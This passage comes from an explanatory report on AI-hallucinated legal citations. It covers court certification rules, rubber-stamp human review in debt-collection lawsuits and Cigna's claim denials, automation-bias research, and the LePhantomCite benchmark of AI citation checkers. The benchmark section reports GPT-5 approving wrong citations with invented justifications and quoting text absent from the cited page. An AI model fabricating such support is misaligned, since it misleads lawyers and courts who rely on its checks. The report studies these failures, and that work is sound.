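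| Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals | Adopted | Those drafted with AI | Accuracy of the AI-generated parts |
| Colorado state courts | Conduct rules amended | None specifically | No new duty |
| Fifth Circuit | Proposal dropped in 2024 | None specifically | No new duty |

The Texas court had expected its amendments to take effect on 1 October. Its standard is narrower than the Tenth Circuit's, as Baker Botts points out, because it does not cover whether an authority supports the argument. A lawyer who accurately quotes a real case but cites it for a point it never addressed could comply with the Texas standard while breaching the Tenth Circuit's rule.

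Federal trial courts have made their own rules. Those in Nebraska and Hawaii require disclosure and verification districtwide. The Eastern District of Texas at first required only self-represented litigants to verify AI output. It extended that duty to everyone in October 2025 because lawyers were making the same mistakes, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*.

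### What a certificate adds to a signature

Lawyers already vouch for their filings by signing them, but a certificate requirement may also give filers notice of their duty to read cases. Under the national rules for federal appeals, a court must put general instructions to lawyers in a local rule, and it cannot punish anyone for breaching a requirement that isn't in a law or rule unless that person had actual notice of it. From January, nobody in the Tenth Circuit can claim that the duty to read cases was unwritten. This probably matters more for litigants without lawyers, since most lawyers have heard of hallucinations by now, but those litigants may never read the local rules.

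A duty to verify every citation also makes a breach clearer. Mason argued that nobody expected him to check 58 cases. He could make that argument under a "reasonable inquiry" standard, but not under a duty to verify, even if the signer can rely on a colleague to do the checking.

The rule should also make fault easier to prove, particularly where a judge has to find bad faith, because a false statement about whether someone checked a citation is much harder to excuse than a mistaken belief about the law. In United States v. Cohen, David Schwartz avoided a sanction because he honestly thought another lawyer had found the three fake cases. If he had needed to certify that a human had verified them, he would have had to ask that lawyer or sign without any basis.

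Easier proof could make checking worthwhile for some lawyers. In the earlier calculation, a lawyer who was nearly certain of a fabrication had an expected loss of about $880 from skipping a $1,000 check, if courts imposed an average penalty for 27% of the errors somebody notices. If a certificate doubled that share to 54%, the expected loss would be about $1,760, more than the check costs. For a lawyer who puts the chance of an error at 1%, it would rise only from $9 to $19. A certificate can influence that lawyer only by making the check routine, however risky the brief seems.

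A certificate can also make people pause before they file, but this depends on its form, and the Tenth Circuit chose a weak one. Signing the filing counts as the certification, so a busy lawyer will do what they did before. Judge Nina Wang, a federal trial judge in Colorado, requires a separate statement with every filing, and her *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* makes everyone who helped draft the filing sign that statement. Rolando Olvera, a federal judge in Texas, asks for a certificate at the start of the case, according to Yeary (2026). The lawyer then promises, possibly months before there is anything to check, that a person will check any AI-drafted text against printed reports or traditional databases.

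Judge John Cronan in New York has a more demanding form for filers who used AI. The Southern District of New York's *Model Certification Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025) includes a box for admitting that the filer did not review the document, with a warning that failing to review it breaks the court's rules. Filers who did review it must describe the steps they took. A judge can test a specific claim, such as "I opened each case on Westlaw," by asking for the search history.

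### Duplication, disclosure and the burden on careful filers

The National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* argues that certificates add practically nothing, because a lawyer who recklessly files unverified citations already breaches Rule 11. This is largely right about the law. In Park v. Kim, the Second Circuit said that lawyers must read the cases they cite. But the lawyers in Jordan had the same general duty, and each thought someone else was doing the checking. A rule that specifically requires someone to verify citations may at least prompt a firm to assign that work.

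Some certificates also discourage lawyers from being honest about using AI. In June 2023, Michael Baylson, a federal judge in Philadelphia, ordered filers to disclose any use of AI in preparing a document. The Volokh Conspiracy's post on the Fifth Circuit proposal described it as a benefit that judges would read briefs more closely if the AI box was ticked. That extra scrutiny gives lawyers who used AI a reason to tick the box saying they didn't, and a court can rarely prove otherwise. Illinois's Supreme Court advises its judges against requiring disclosure, though several require it anyway. The Tenth Circuit avoids the problem by not asking lawyers whether they used AI.

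In April 2026, Wang rejected a plaintiff's argument that her disclosure order compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) compares such orders to the word-count certificates that courts have long required.

The Tenth Circuit's rule adds little work for careful lawyers, who already read their cases and have no extra form to complete. Wang's order adds more, because even a filing prepared without AI needs a certificate. The Tenth Circuit's rule is much harder for self-represented litigants, because deciding whether a case supports an argument takes legal training. The National Law Review asked the court to give them plain-language examples and chances to correct minor mistakes. The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel has a workable model. It strikes a filing that contains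 AI errors but gives the party 14 days to submit a corrected one, which protects the court from the false citation without ending an inexperienced litigant's case.

A certificate also cannot prove that anyone did the check. In June 2025, after a magistrate judge found that Hersh had acted recklessly in another case, she swore to a court, as managing attorney, that her firm had taken steps to reinforce diligence and candour. She filed the Fletcher brief about three months later. In Coomer v. Lindell, the lead lawyer told Wang that he had checked the citations in a brief that twice described a trial court's decision as a Tenth Circuit ruling. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* (2026) quotes Wang's "significant amount of skepticism" that human error alone explained the mistakes. She could doubt his account, but the brief contained no record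 of the check to test it against.

### Whether earlier orders reduced errors

Fabricated citations have continued in courts with certification orders. Magistrate Judge Jason Robertson of the Eastern District of Oklahoma had published guidelines requiring disclosure and certification. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), he found that lawyers had breached both the guidelines and Rule 11. *The essential human dimension in legal drafting* reports that 11 filings contained 28 false or misleading citations, half of them to cases that did not exist. Robertson fined four lawyers a total of $6,000 and ordered them to pay legal fees.

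Wang has had similar cases. Ropes & Gray lists Berg v. United Airlines, an October 2025 case in which a self-represented plaintiff's misuse of AI breached both Wang's practice standards and Rule 11. Wang adopted her certification order that December, but in September 2026 she struck a document with false citations from a serviceman suing Colorado's tax authority without a lawyer. The National Law Review's *When the Robot Lies* reports that she refused to let him file a corrected version. Some of his citations named the wrong court, while others identified a real case correctly but misdescribed it.

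More than 1,500 US incidents in three years show that certificates don't stop all errors, but they can't show whether errors became less common. The total includes incidents in courts with no disclosure requirement and leaves out any filing that a certificate improved. The National Law Review therefore goes too far when it concludes from these incidents that disclosure requirements are not working.

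Colorado could provide a better test. Wang and at least one colleague, Judge S. Kato Crews, require certificates, but other judges in the same court do not. If similar cases reach both groups, researchers could compare how the share of filings with false citations changed in each group after the orders began. They would have to check a random sample of filings rather than count rulings, since judges who demand certificates may also look harder for errors. Until then, the case for the Tenth Circuit's rule depends mostly on reasoning about incentives.

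### Who checks the judges

Judges also make citation errors. The Fifth Circuit's 2024 notice telling lawyers to check their filings cited a rule about forms for bankruptcy appeals instead of the one about lawyers' conduct. The National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* credits Utsav Gupta, a Stanford master's student, with finding the error more than two years later. By then, a law firm had used the wrong rule in its analysis and another judge had cited it. There is no evidence that AI caused the error, and a dropped digit would explain it. The court has since corrected the notice.

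Two federal judges withdrew rulings with more serious errors in July 2025. Julien Neals in New Jersey had issued a decision that invented quotations and misdescribed cases in a securities lawsuit. Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in an order that named people who were not parties to the case. Lawyers in both cases pointed out the errors. In letters to Senator Charles Grassley that became public in October, Neals said that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

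Judges sign their orders, but Rule 11 does not apply to them, and nobody can make them pay the fees of a lawyer who finds a fabricated quotation. The parties can ask for a correction or appeal, but the order may already be in force, so an error in it can do more immediate damage than one in a brief. In interim guidance issued at the end of July 2025, the federal courts' administrative office advised judges and staff to verify AI output independently and warned them against leaving decisions to AI. The guidance does not require a certificate like the one the Tenth Circuit will require from lawyers.

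Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft, and his staff to print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final version. The printouts do not prove that anyone read the cases, but a fabricated case would be obvious because its printout would be missing. An appeals court could ask lawyers for something similar, such as a link to each cited case, so its clerks could confirm within minutes that the cases exist.

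## Approval in seconds: debt-collection lawsuits and Cigna's claim denials

The Tenth Circuit's rule requires a person to verify every citation, but it does not specify how long the check should take. Two American cases, neither involving generative AI, suggest what can happen to such a requirement when there is a lot of work to approve. A law firm and a health insurer each automated most of a process and kept a qualified professional at the end to approve the results. Internal records later gave outsiders a rough idea of how long each approval took.

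### A lawyer who approved 663 lawsuits in a day

Midland Funding bought Daniel Bock's credit card debt and hired a New Jersey law firm, Pressler and Pressler, to collect $8,021.57. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, Judge Kevin McNulty (2014) described how the firm turned Midland's data into a lawsuit. Staff who were not lawyers checked that the file was complete, and software checked that Bock was not dead or bankrupt. The firm sent him a letter and waited 35 days. Two more teams without lawyers then checked the file again and filled in a standard one-page complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit.

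The complaint then went to Ralph Gulko, the lawyer who approved the firm's New Jersey complaints. It appeared on one of his monitors, with a summary of the data and any warnings on the other. If everything matched, he typed "GD", for "good", which added his electronic signature and sent the complaint for filing.

Gulko approved or rejected 300 to 400 complaints on an average day and as many as 1,000 on some days. On 20 October 2011 he reviewed 673 and rejected 10. Bock's file was open for four seconds. Other files may have taken longer, but even if Gulko worked for eight hours without a break, he had an average of 43 seconds for each.

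Nobody at the firm had seen Bock's card agreement or the document that transferred the debt to Midland, although the complaint began by stating that Midland owned the account. Bock settled with Midland for $3,000. He also sued the law firm in federal court.

### The "meaningful involvement" doctrine

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids debt collectors to mislead people, including by falsely implying that a communication comes from a lawyer. Federal appeals courts built the doctrine of "meaningful involvement" on that ban in cases about collection letters. In the leading case, Clomon v. Jackson (1993), a collection agency sent about a million letters a year for a magazine publisher with a copy of one lawyer's signature. The lawyer had approved the form letter but never looked at any debtor's file. The court held that a signature implies that the lawyer has formed an opinion about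 the particular case. In Nielson v. Dickerson (2002), another lawyer looked at nearly every account, but for perhaps a few seconds each, and the court called this a "veneer" of compliance.

McNulty extended the doctrine from letters to lawsuits. Under his test, a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has

1. drafted it or carefully reviewed it, and
2. made a reasonable inquiry, sufficient to believe in good faith that the facts and the law support the claim.

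McNulty took the second requirement from Rule 11 and New Jersey's version of it, but the wrong here differs from a Rule 11 violation. The firm argued that everything in its complaint was true. He replied that the complaint was misleading because it implied that a lawyer had been involved. A debtor can therefore win without finding any error in the complaint, and the firm cannot avoid liability by withdrawing it, as it might under Rule 11's safe harbor.

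McNulty did not object to automation itself or set a minimum review time. He also declined to list the documents a lawyer must read, although a New York judge had listed them in 2009. Gulko's four seconds were too few by any standard, and the missing documents would have been a serious problem even if he had taken longer.

Bock received $1,000, the most the Act allows one person in statutory damages. Reviewing each of that day's 673 complaints for five minutes would have taken 56 hours and cost about $16,800 at $300 an hour. On damages alone, the review would have paid for itself only if at least 17 of those debtors, or 2.5%, were likely to sue and win. The Act also makes a losing collector pay the debtor's legal fees, which can easily exceed $1,000, so fewer successful suits would have justified the review.

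### Whether the doctrine still holds

The firm appealed, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, supported Bock, arguing that four seconds was too short "under any conceivable standard" in a brief quoted in insideARM's *CFPB Files Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case*. The appeals court never ruled on that argument. While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court held in Spokeo v. Robins that people can sue in federal court over a breach of a statute only if it caused them concrete harm. In July 2016 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, set aside Bock's judgment and asked McNulty to apply the new test. McNulty (2017) restored the judgment in a second opinion, *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, holding that the Act gives debtors a substantive right not to be misled and that Bock had suffered a real injury.

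Consumer Financial Services Law (2016), a legal blog, describes a "string of decisions" in which other New Jersey judges refused to extend the first ruling. In one, the judge dismissed the case because the debtor had not said how many lawyers the firm employed, how many had reviewed the complaint, or over what period. A debtor can rarely know these things before the firm has to hand over its records. Bock's case succeeded because the firm's own computer had logged the four seconds.

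The doctrine still stands, since no higher court has rejected it. Several appeals courts have endorsed it for letters, but for lawsuits it depends mainly on trial judges like McNulty, whose rulings do not bind other judges. The Supreme Court tightened the test for harm again in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), so a debtor in Bock's position, who owed the money and settled, would now find it harder to stay in federal court. In 2019 the CFPB proposed a rule that would have told lawyers what review was enough, but left that part out of the final version in 2020.

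### What the regulator made the firm do

The CFPB had meanwhile acted against Pressler and Pressler, a firm that filed more than 500,000 lawsuits between 2009 and 2014, according to an article on JD Supra. American Banker's *CFPB Charges Debt Collection Firm Over Robo Lawsuits* reports that the firm's website listed 19 lawyers and more than 280 employees, and that the lawyers sometimes spent less than 30 seconds on a case. The firm won most of the lawsuits by default because the debtors did not defend themselves. An opposing lawyer often catches fabricated citations in court filings, but these lawsuits usually had no opponent, so if the firm's lawyer did not check the debt, probably nobody did.

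In April 2016 the firm and its named partners agreed to pay $1 million, and one of its clients, the debt buyer New Century Financial Services, agreed to pay $1.5 million. The $1 million comes to about $2 for each lawsuit, or 24 seconds of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour.

The other terms of the order probably mattered more. The CFPB said that before suing or threatening to sue, the firm and its partners must obtain and review documents about the specific account that show the debt is accurate and enforceable. They must also keep extensive records and, according to Carlton Fields' *CFPB Sanctions Law Firm and Debt Buyer*, put account information in the court file before they obtain a final default judgment. The filing gives a judge something to check when the debtor does not appear.

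The JD Supra article objects that a federal agency took over professional judgment when it decided which documents a lawyer must read. The order does limit a lawyer's discretion, but only over what to read. The lawyer still decides whether the documents justify a lawsuit. Gulko could not make that decision because he never saw the documents.

### Cigna's batches

The health insurer Cigna's PXDX system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the diagnosis on a bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. Cigna pays if the diagnosis is on the list; otherwise, the claim can go to a company doctor, who signs the denial.

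In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours of work for all the doctors combined. One of them, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in January and February. A former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 claims at a time took ten seconds, and former employees said the doctors never saw the patients' records.

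When denials became cheap to approve, Cigna began denying small claims that it used to pay. An ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor reviewed the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars. That expense had protected patients, because the company paid many small bills rather than review them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and it did so after estimating that it would reject 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving $2.4 million. The estimated saving was about $135 per claim, less than an ordinary denial would have cost.

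Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the team behind PXDX, told ProPublica that the system identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. At five minutes each, 300,000 claims would indeed take 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the two months. But if a doctor costs $200 an hour, a five-minute review costs about $17, which would have left most of the $135 saving on the nerve test. Requesting medical records for every claim would have cost more.

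Dopke denied coverage for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US public insurance scheme for older people, overturned more than 80% of the denials that patients appealed in 2023, according to the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 80% figure can't be applied to all denials. But if 5% of patients appealed PXDX denials and 80% of them won, appeals would reverse only 4% of the denials, and any mistakes among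 the other 96% would stand.

### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna (2023) said that PXDX is simple matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and that it covers about 50 low-cost procedures. According to Cigna, the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and most patients whose claims are denied pay nothing extra. Cigna also said that the denials make up less than 1% of all claims, which is compatible with ProPublica's figure of 300,000 denials every two months. At that rate, Cigna would deny 1.8 million claims a year, which is below 1% if its 18 million members average more than ten claims each per year.

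Cigna called the average of 1.2 seconds inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document in which both sides set out their positions. It said its doctors approved a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim. Cigna and the former employees disagree about how much the doctors did, but neither says the doctors read the patient's medical records.

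Policyholders sued Cigna in California in 2023. Cigna had said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and it argued that it met that commitment because its medical directors used the software. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in March 2025. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) quotes his objection to letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". As in Bock, the claim depends on a promise of professional judgment, and the plaintiffs can win on it without proving that the software's answer was wrong.

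The ruling was preliminary, and Cigna won part of it. Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms entitling them to payment. He also dismissed three of the six plaintiffs after Cigna produced evidence that PXDX had not handled their insurance claims. The remaining plaintiffs can sue for breach of Cigna's duty to act in its members' interests, and some can also sue under California's unfair competition law. Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed* notes that the breach-of-duty claim could lead to changes in how Cigna handles insurance claims.

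One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case in August 2026. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported that on 30 October, apparently in the same lawsuit, Cigna members asked a federal court in California to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under the schedule the parties proposed in that filing, Cigna's opposition was due in January 2027. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than four and a half years after ProPublica's report. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

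Since January 2025 California has barred insurers from letting AI or similar software deny care as medically unnecessary, and reserved that decision for a licensed clinician. In July 2026 Arizona began requiring a medical director to personally review such denials and exercise independent judgment. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply with that state's existing law. To enforce any of these rules, a regulator still has to find out what the doctor looked at.

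### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Professionals with much more time than Gulko also miss errors, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss there was about 28 points.

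Radiologists had shown the same weakness earlier. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 of them to classify breast scans with help from what they believed was an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were misled more often, and their accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

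These experiments probably understate the problem for someone in Gulko's position, because the errors in them were common. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. More accurate software could therefore make its remaining errors harder for people to find.

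Planted errors can counteract this. In a later study, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) inserted short bursts of images with many targets and told the volunteers how they had done. The volunteers then missed fewer of the rare targets. The feedback matters because a reviewer who never hears about missed errors has no reason to slow down.

A lighter workload also helps. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers monitor an automated system in a flight simulation. The volunteers caught nearly every failure when monitoring was their only task, and far fewer when they had two other tasks to do by hand.

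The evidence for having reviewers form a view before they see the AI's is more mixed. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made 199 online volunteers decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. The volunteers disliked the designs that helped most, which suggests that busy professionals would try to avoid them. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Reviewers who decide first may therefore catch more errors but also reject more good work. The method also takes a lot of time, because a lawyer who forms an independent view of every complaint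 has done most of the work that automation was supposed to save.

More time is necessary but not sufficient. The doctors in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes per case, hundreds of times as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly took.

### Measuring real review

Stanford Law School's post on the accountability lag, which uses PXDX as an example, says that meaningful accountability requires access to the evidence and authority to intervene. An organization can measure whether reviewers have both, how long they take, and how often they withhold approval.

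| Measure | Gulko, 20 October 2011 | Cigna's doctors, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 4 seconds for Bock, at most 43 on average | 1.2 seconds on average, which Cigna disputes |
| Share rejected | 10 of 673 (1.5%) | Not published |
| Evidence in front of the reviewer | Summary data, without the card agreement or transfer of the debt | Codes and coverage policy, without patient records |
| Power to refuse | Yes | Yes, according to Cigna |

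Time per item is the easiest measure to collect and is best for detecting reviews that were too fast to be real. An organization can time a careful person doing the full check on a few dozen items, then investigate any reviewer whose average is far below that person's. A long time is little proof that the reviewer did the check, because they can leave a file open and do something else.

The rejection rate is harder to interpret. Let *e* be the share of items with an error, *r* the reviewer's recall, meaning the share of those errors that the reviewer finds, and *f* the rate of false alarms, meaning the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Then

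rejection rate = *e* × *r* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Even if every complaint Gulko rejected was faulty, his 1.5% rejection rate could mean that 1.5% of the complaints were faulty and he caught them all, or that 15% were faulty and he caught one in ten. His second monitor also displayed warnings from the earlier checks, so he may not have found any of the ten complaints he rejected himself. Counting only the rejections that no earlier check had flagged would better measure what the reviewer adds.

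A law firm, for example, could distinguish between the two explanations by planting errors in its internal drafts. A reviewer who finds 40 of 50 planted errors catches about 80% of such errors, give or take 11 percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, including those that reviewers can find only by opening the underlying documents. A misspelled name would have tested whether Gulko compared his two screens, but not whether he checked that Midland owned the debt.

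An organization can design its process to give reviewers access to the evidence, and it can log whether they opened the contract or medical record before approving. Such a log would have immediately exposed both processes, whatever the average review time. Outsiders could also ask for the log, whereas the debtors in the later New Jersey cases had no such record to request.

Professionals with the power to refuse also need enough time to use it. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, who reviewed requests for care that Cigna's nurses had already assessed. She found files with the wrong name, the wrong body part or the wrong disease. In one, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. She said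 her bosses put her on a performance plan and told her to work faster. Cigna ranked its doctors' speed, and more than 70 of them could compare their monthly totals on a shared spreadsheet, according to a copy of the article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Cigna replied that it does not let doctors rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation and expects thorough, independent reviews.

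Cigna was therefore already recording time per item, but as a measure of productivity. A regulator could use the same spreadsheet to find the doctors who were too fast. The incentive to rush would remain as long as the employer rewards output, and generative AI adds to that incentive. In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang report from a panel of managers in New Zealand that reviewers used to do about 20% of the work on a document and now do more than 80%. Reviewers sometimes let things through because they cannot keep up, according to the panel. When these experts burn out and leave, they may be replaced by less experienced colleagues who trust the machine more and sign faster.

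## Software that checks citations: the LePhantomCite test

Software is the obvious candidate for keeping up with AI-drafted work because, unlike an overloaded reviewer, it can run the same check on the thousandth citation as on the first. How much of the checking it can take over depends on the kind of error, since it is much better at confirming that a case exists than at judging whether the case supports the sentence that cites it.

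### Five kinds of citation error

An American case citation gives the location of a decision and of the passage the lawyer relies on. In "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767", the decision begins on page 762 of volume 997 of a series of law reports, and the passage is on page 767. Liu and colleagues, the Princeton team that measured how often ChatGPT fabricates citations, also studied errors in real court filings and sorted them into five kinds.

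| Error | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | A litigant in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist | A database lookup |
| Mismatched name | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited Tinch v. Video Industrial Services with a Westlaw number that belongs to Dolberry v. Jakob | A database lookup |
| Wrong page | A brief cites page 511 of a decision for a passage on page 514 | The opinion, with page numbers |
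| Misquotation | A plaintiff in Colorado quoted a line from Chambers v. NASCO that is not in the decision | The text of the opinion |
| Misrepresented source | A lawyer cited Blackwell v. Eskin for what a defamation plaintiff must show, which the decision does not discuss | A reading of the opinion |

A wrong or missing page number makes a judge search the whole decision for the cited passage. A federal court in Ohio warned a lawyer that it would disregard citations that gave no page number.

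### Looking up a case on CourtListener

Anyone can do the database lookup for free on CourtListener, a site run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that typing in a citation opens the case it points to. The public page handles one citation at a time. Since 2024, software developers have been able to submit a whole brief to a bulk version, which checks each citation against more than 18 million in the database and flags any it cannot find. Users can also connect an AI assistant to CourtListener so that the assistant searches real cases while drafting.

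A match shows only that the reference leads to a real case. The user still has to compare the names and read the opinion. CourtListener also can't yet show whether a later court overturned the decision. Lawyers use a paid service called a citator for that, and Free Law Project is building a free one.

A failed lookup is weaker evidence of fabrication than it seems. Liu and colleagues searched CourtListener for 27,949 citations from briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and found no match for 2,854 (about 10%). Most of the unmatched citations used Westlaw or Lexis reference numbers. At that rate, the lookup would fail to find about three citations in a brief with 30 genuine ones. If 1% of all citations were fabricated, it would flag about ten genuine citations for every fabricated one.

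Checking citations is easier in Canada, where the free database CanLII covers courts in every province. A tribunal in Ontario has said that a simple CanLII search is enough to verify that a case exists. American judges can't assume that a litigant without a lawyer can check a case this way.

### How the test works

LePhantomCite is the Princeton team's test of whether AI can catch all five kinds of error. It has 1,300 short excerpts containing 4,499 citations and 1,107 errors. The researchers took 1,000 of the excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs of 2012 to 2021 and planted errors in half of them:

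- For a non-existent case, they made up a series of law reports and chose random volume and page numbers.
- For a mismatched name, they swapped in the name or reference of another real case, and did so throughout the brief so that no correct copy gave the error away.
- For a wrong page, they substituted an earlier page of the same decision.
- For a misquotation, they had a language model replace one or two words with synonyms.
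- For a misrepresented source, they had the model change the meaning of the legal rule.

The other 300 excerpts come from an earlier study that had language models describe a court's decision from only the case's reference and year. The team checked all 300 against Westlaw and could confirm only 42 as accurate.

The researchers then ran five models on 390 of the excerpts. Each model worked once from the excerpt alone and once as an agent, which could take up to 30 steps and use tools to search CourtListener and the web, open an opinion, and search its text. The team also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, in Anthropic's own agent software.

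### What the models caught

GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors with tools and 58.2% without them. The table shows the recall of three models with tools.

| Error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 18.9% | 50.9% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Misrepresented source | 83.2% | 60.3% | 48.9% |

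The team's earlier figures for GPT-5 were similar except for wrong pages. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, May 2026) reported a recall of 84.0% for misrepresented sources but only 18.2% for wrong pages. The newer figure for wrong pages, 52.8%, has a margin of error of 16 percentage points either way because the test included only about 50 wrong pages.

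The agent also raised many false alarms. Only 40.8% of GPT-5's flags pointed to a real error. If the 390 excerpts contain their proportional share of the citations, GPT-5 raised roughly 37 false flags for every 100 correct citations. About three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.8's flags were right, which works out at about six false flags per 100 correct citations, but it found only 62.8% of the errors.

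Some of these false alarms come from gaps in the database. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not match. Gemini flagged 66% of them as errors, GPT-5 25% and Claude 11%. The better agents looked for other evidence, such as a court filing elsewhere on the web that cited the same case.

The perfect score on non-existent cases probably overstates the models' ability, because a reference to a series of law reports that does not exist is easier to spot than a typical ChatGPT fabrication, which names a real series and a plausible page. The misquotations may be harder to spot than most real ones, since only a word or two had been changed. GPT-5 also ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, sometimes because it kept repeating a failed search, so a higher limit would probably raise its recall. But a typical excerpt has two citations, and the longest brief the team collected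 has more than 1,000.

The agent also found more than ten human errors in the original briefs. One brief cited volume 216 of a series instead of volume 276.

### Why wrong pages are hard to catch

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result on wrong pages to missing information. Official page numbers often come from commercial publishers, and free databases leave many out. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved lacked usable text or page numbers. In one case, GPT-5 confirmed that two quotations were genuine but could not tell which page they were on.

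Missing page numbers are only part of the explanation. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave models the text of the cited page, so they had nothing to look up. GPT-5 still accepted 23% of the wrong pages in legal briefs and 44% of those in court opinions. The models nearly always detected the error when Verma substituted an unrelated case, but had trouble when the wrong page came from the right case, because it often discussed the same dispute and they treated a shared topic as support.

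One court opinion cited page 364 of a decision about a Trump casino for the rule that readers must take statements in context. Verma changed the reference to page 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved the citation and quoted a sentence about context that is not on that page. It invented a justification of this kind for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted. A lawyer who reads the checker's explanation instead of the page could therefore trust a wrong citation because of a made-up justification.

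Better instructions help. Verma told the models to look for the quoted words on the page and not to claim that a page states something unless it does. On briefs, Claude Opus 4.6 then caught 77% of the errors, up from 54%, while its false alarms rose only from 5.4% to 7.1% of correct citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash also caught more errors, but its false alarms tripled to 37%.

Ordinary text search may be better than a language model for checking quotations. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a direct quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time. A text search would have caught most of these errors, though it would need to allow for brackets and omitted words.

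Models do better when they have the whole opinion and the error is about what the court decided. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models recent decisions of New York's highest court and 3,396 one-line descriptions of them, some deliberately made false. The models had to classify each description as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the decision. The best were correct up to 97% of the time. They were better at spotting contradictions, such as "affirmed" changed to "reversed", than at spotting claims the decision never addressed. The hardest descriptions to classify mentioned a plausible precedent the court had not cited.

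### A thousand briefs

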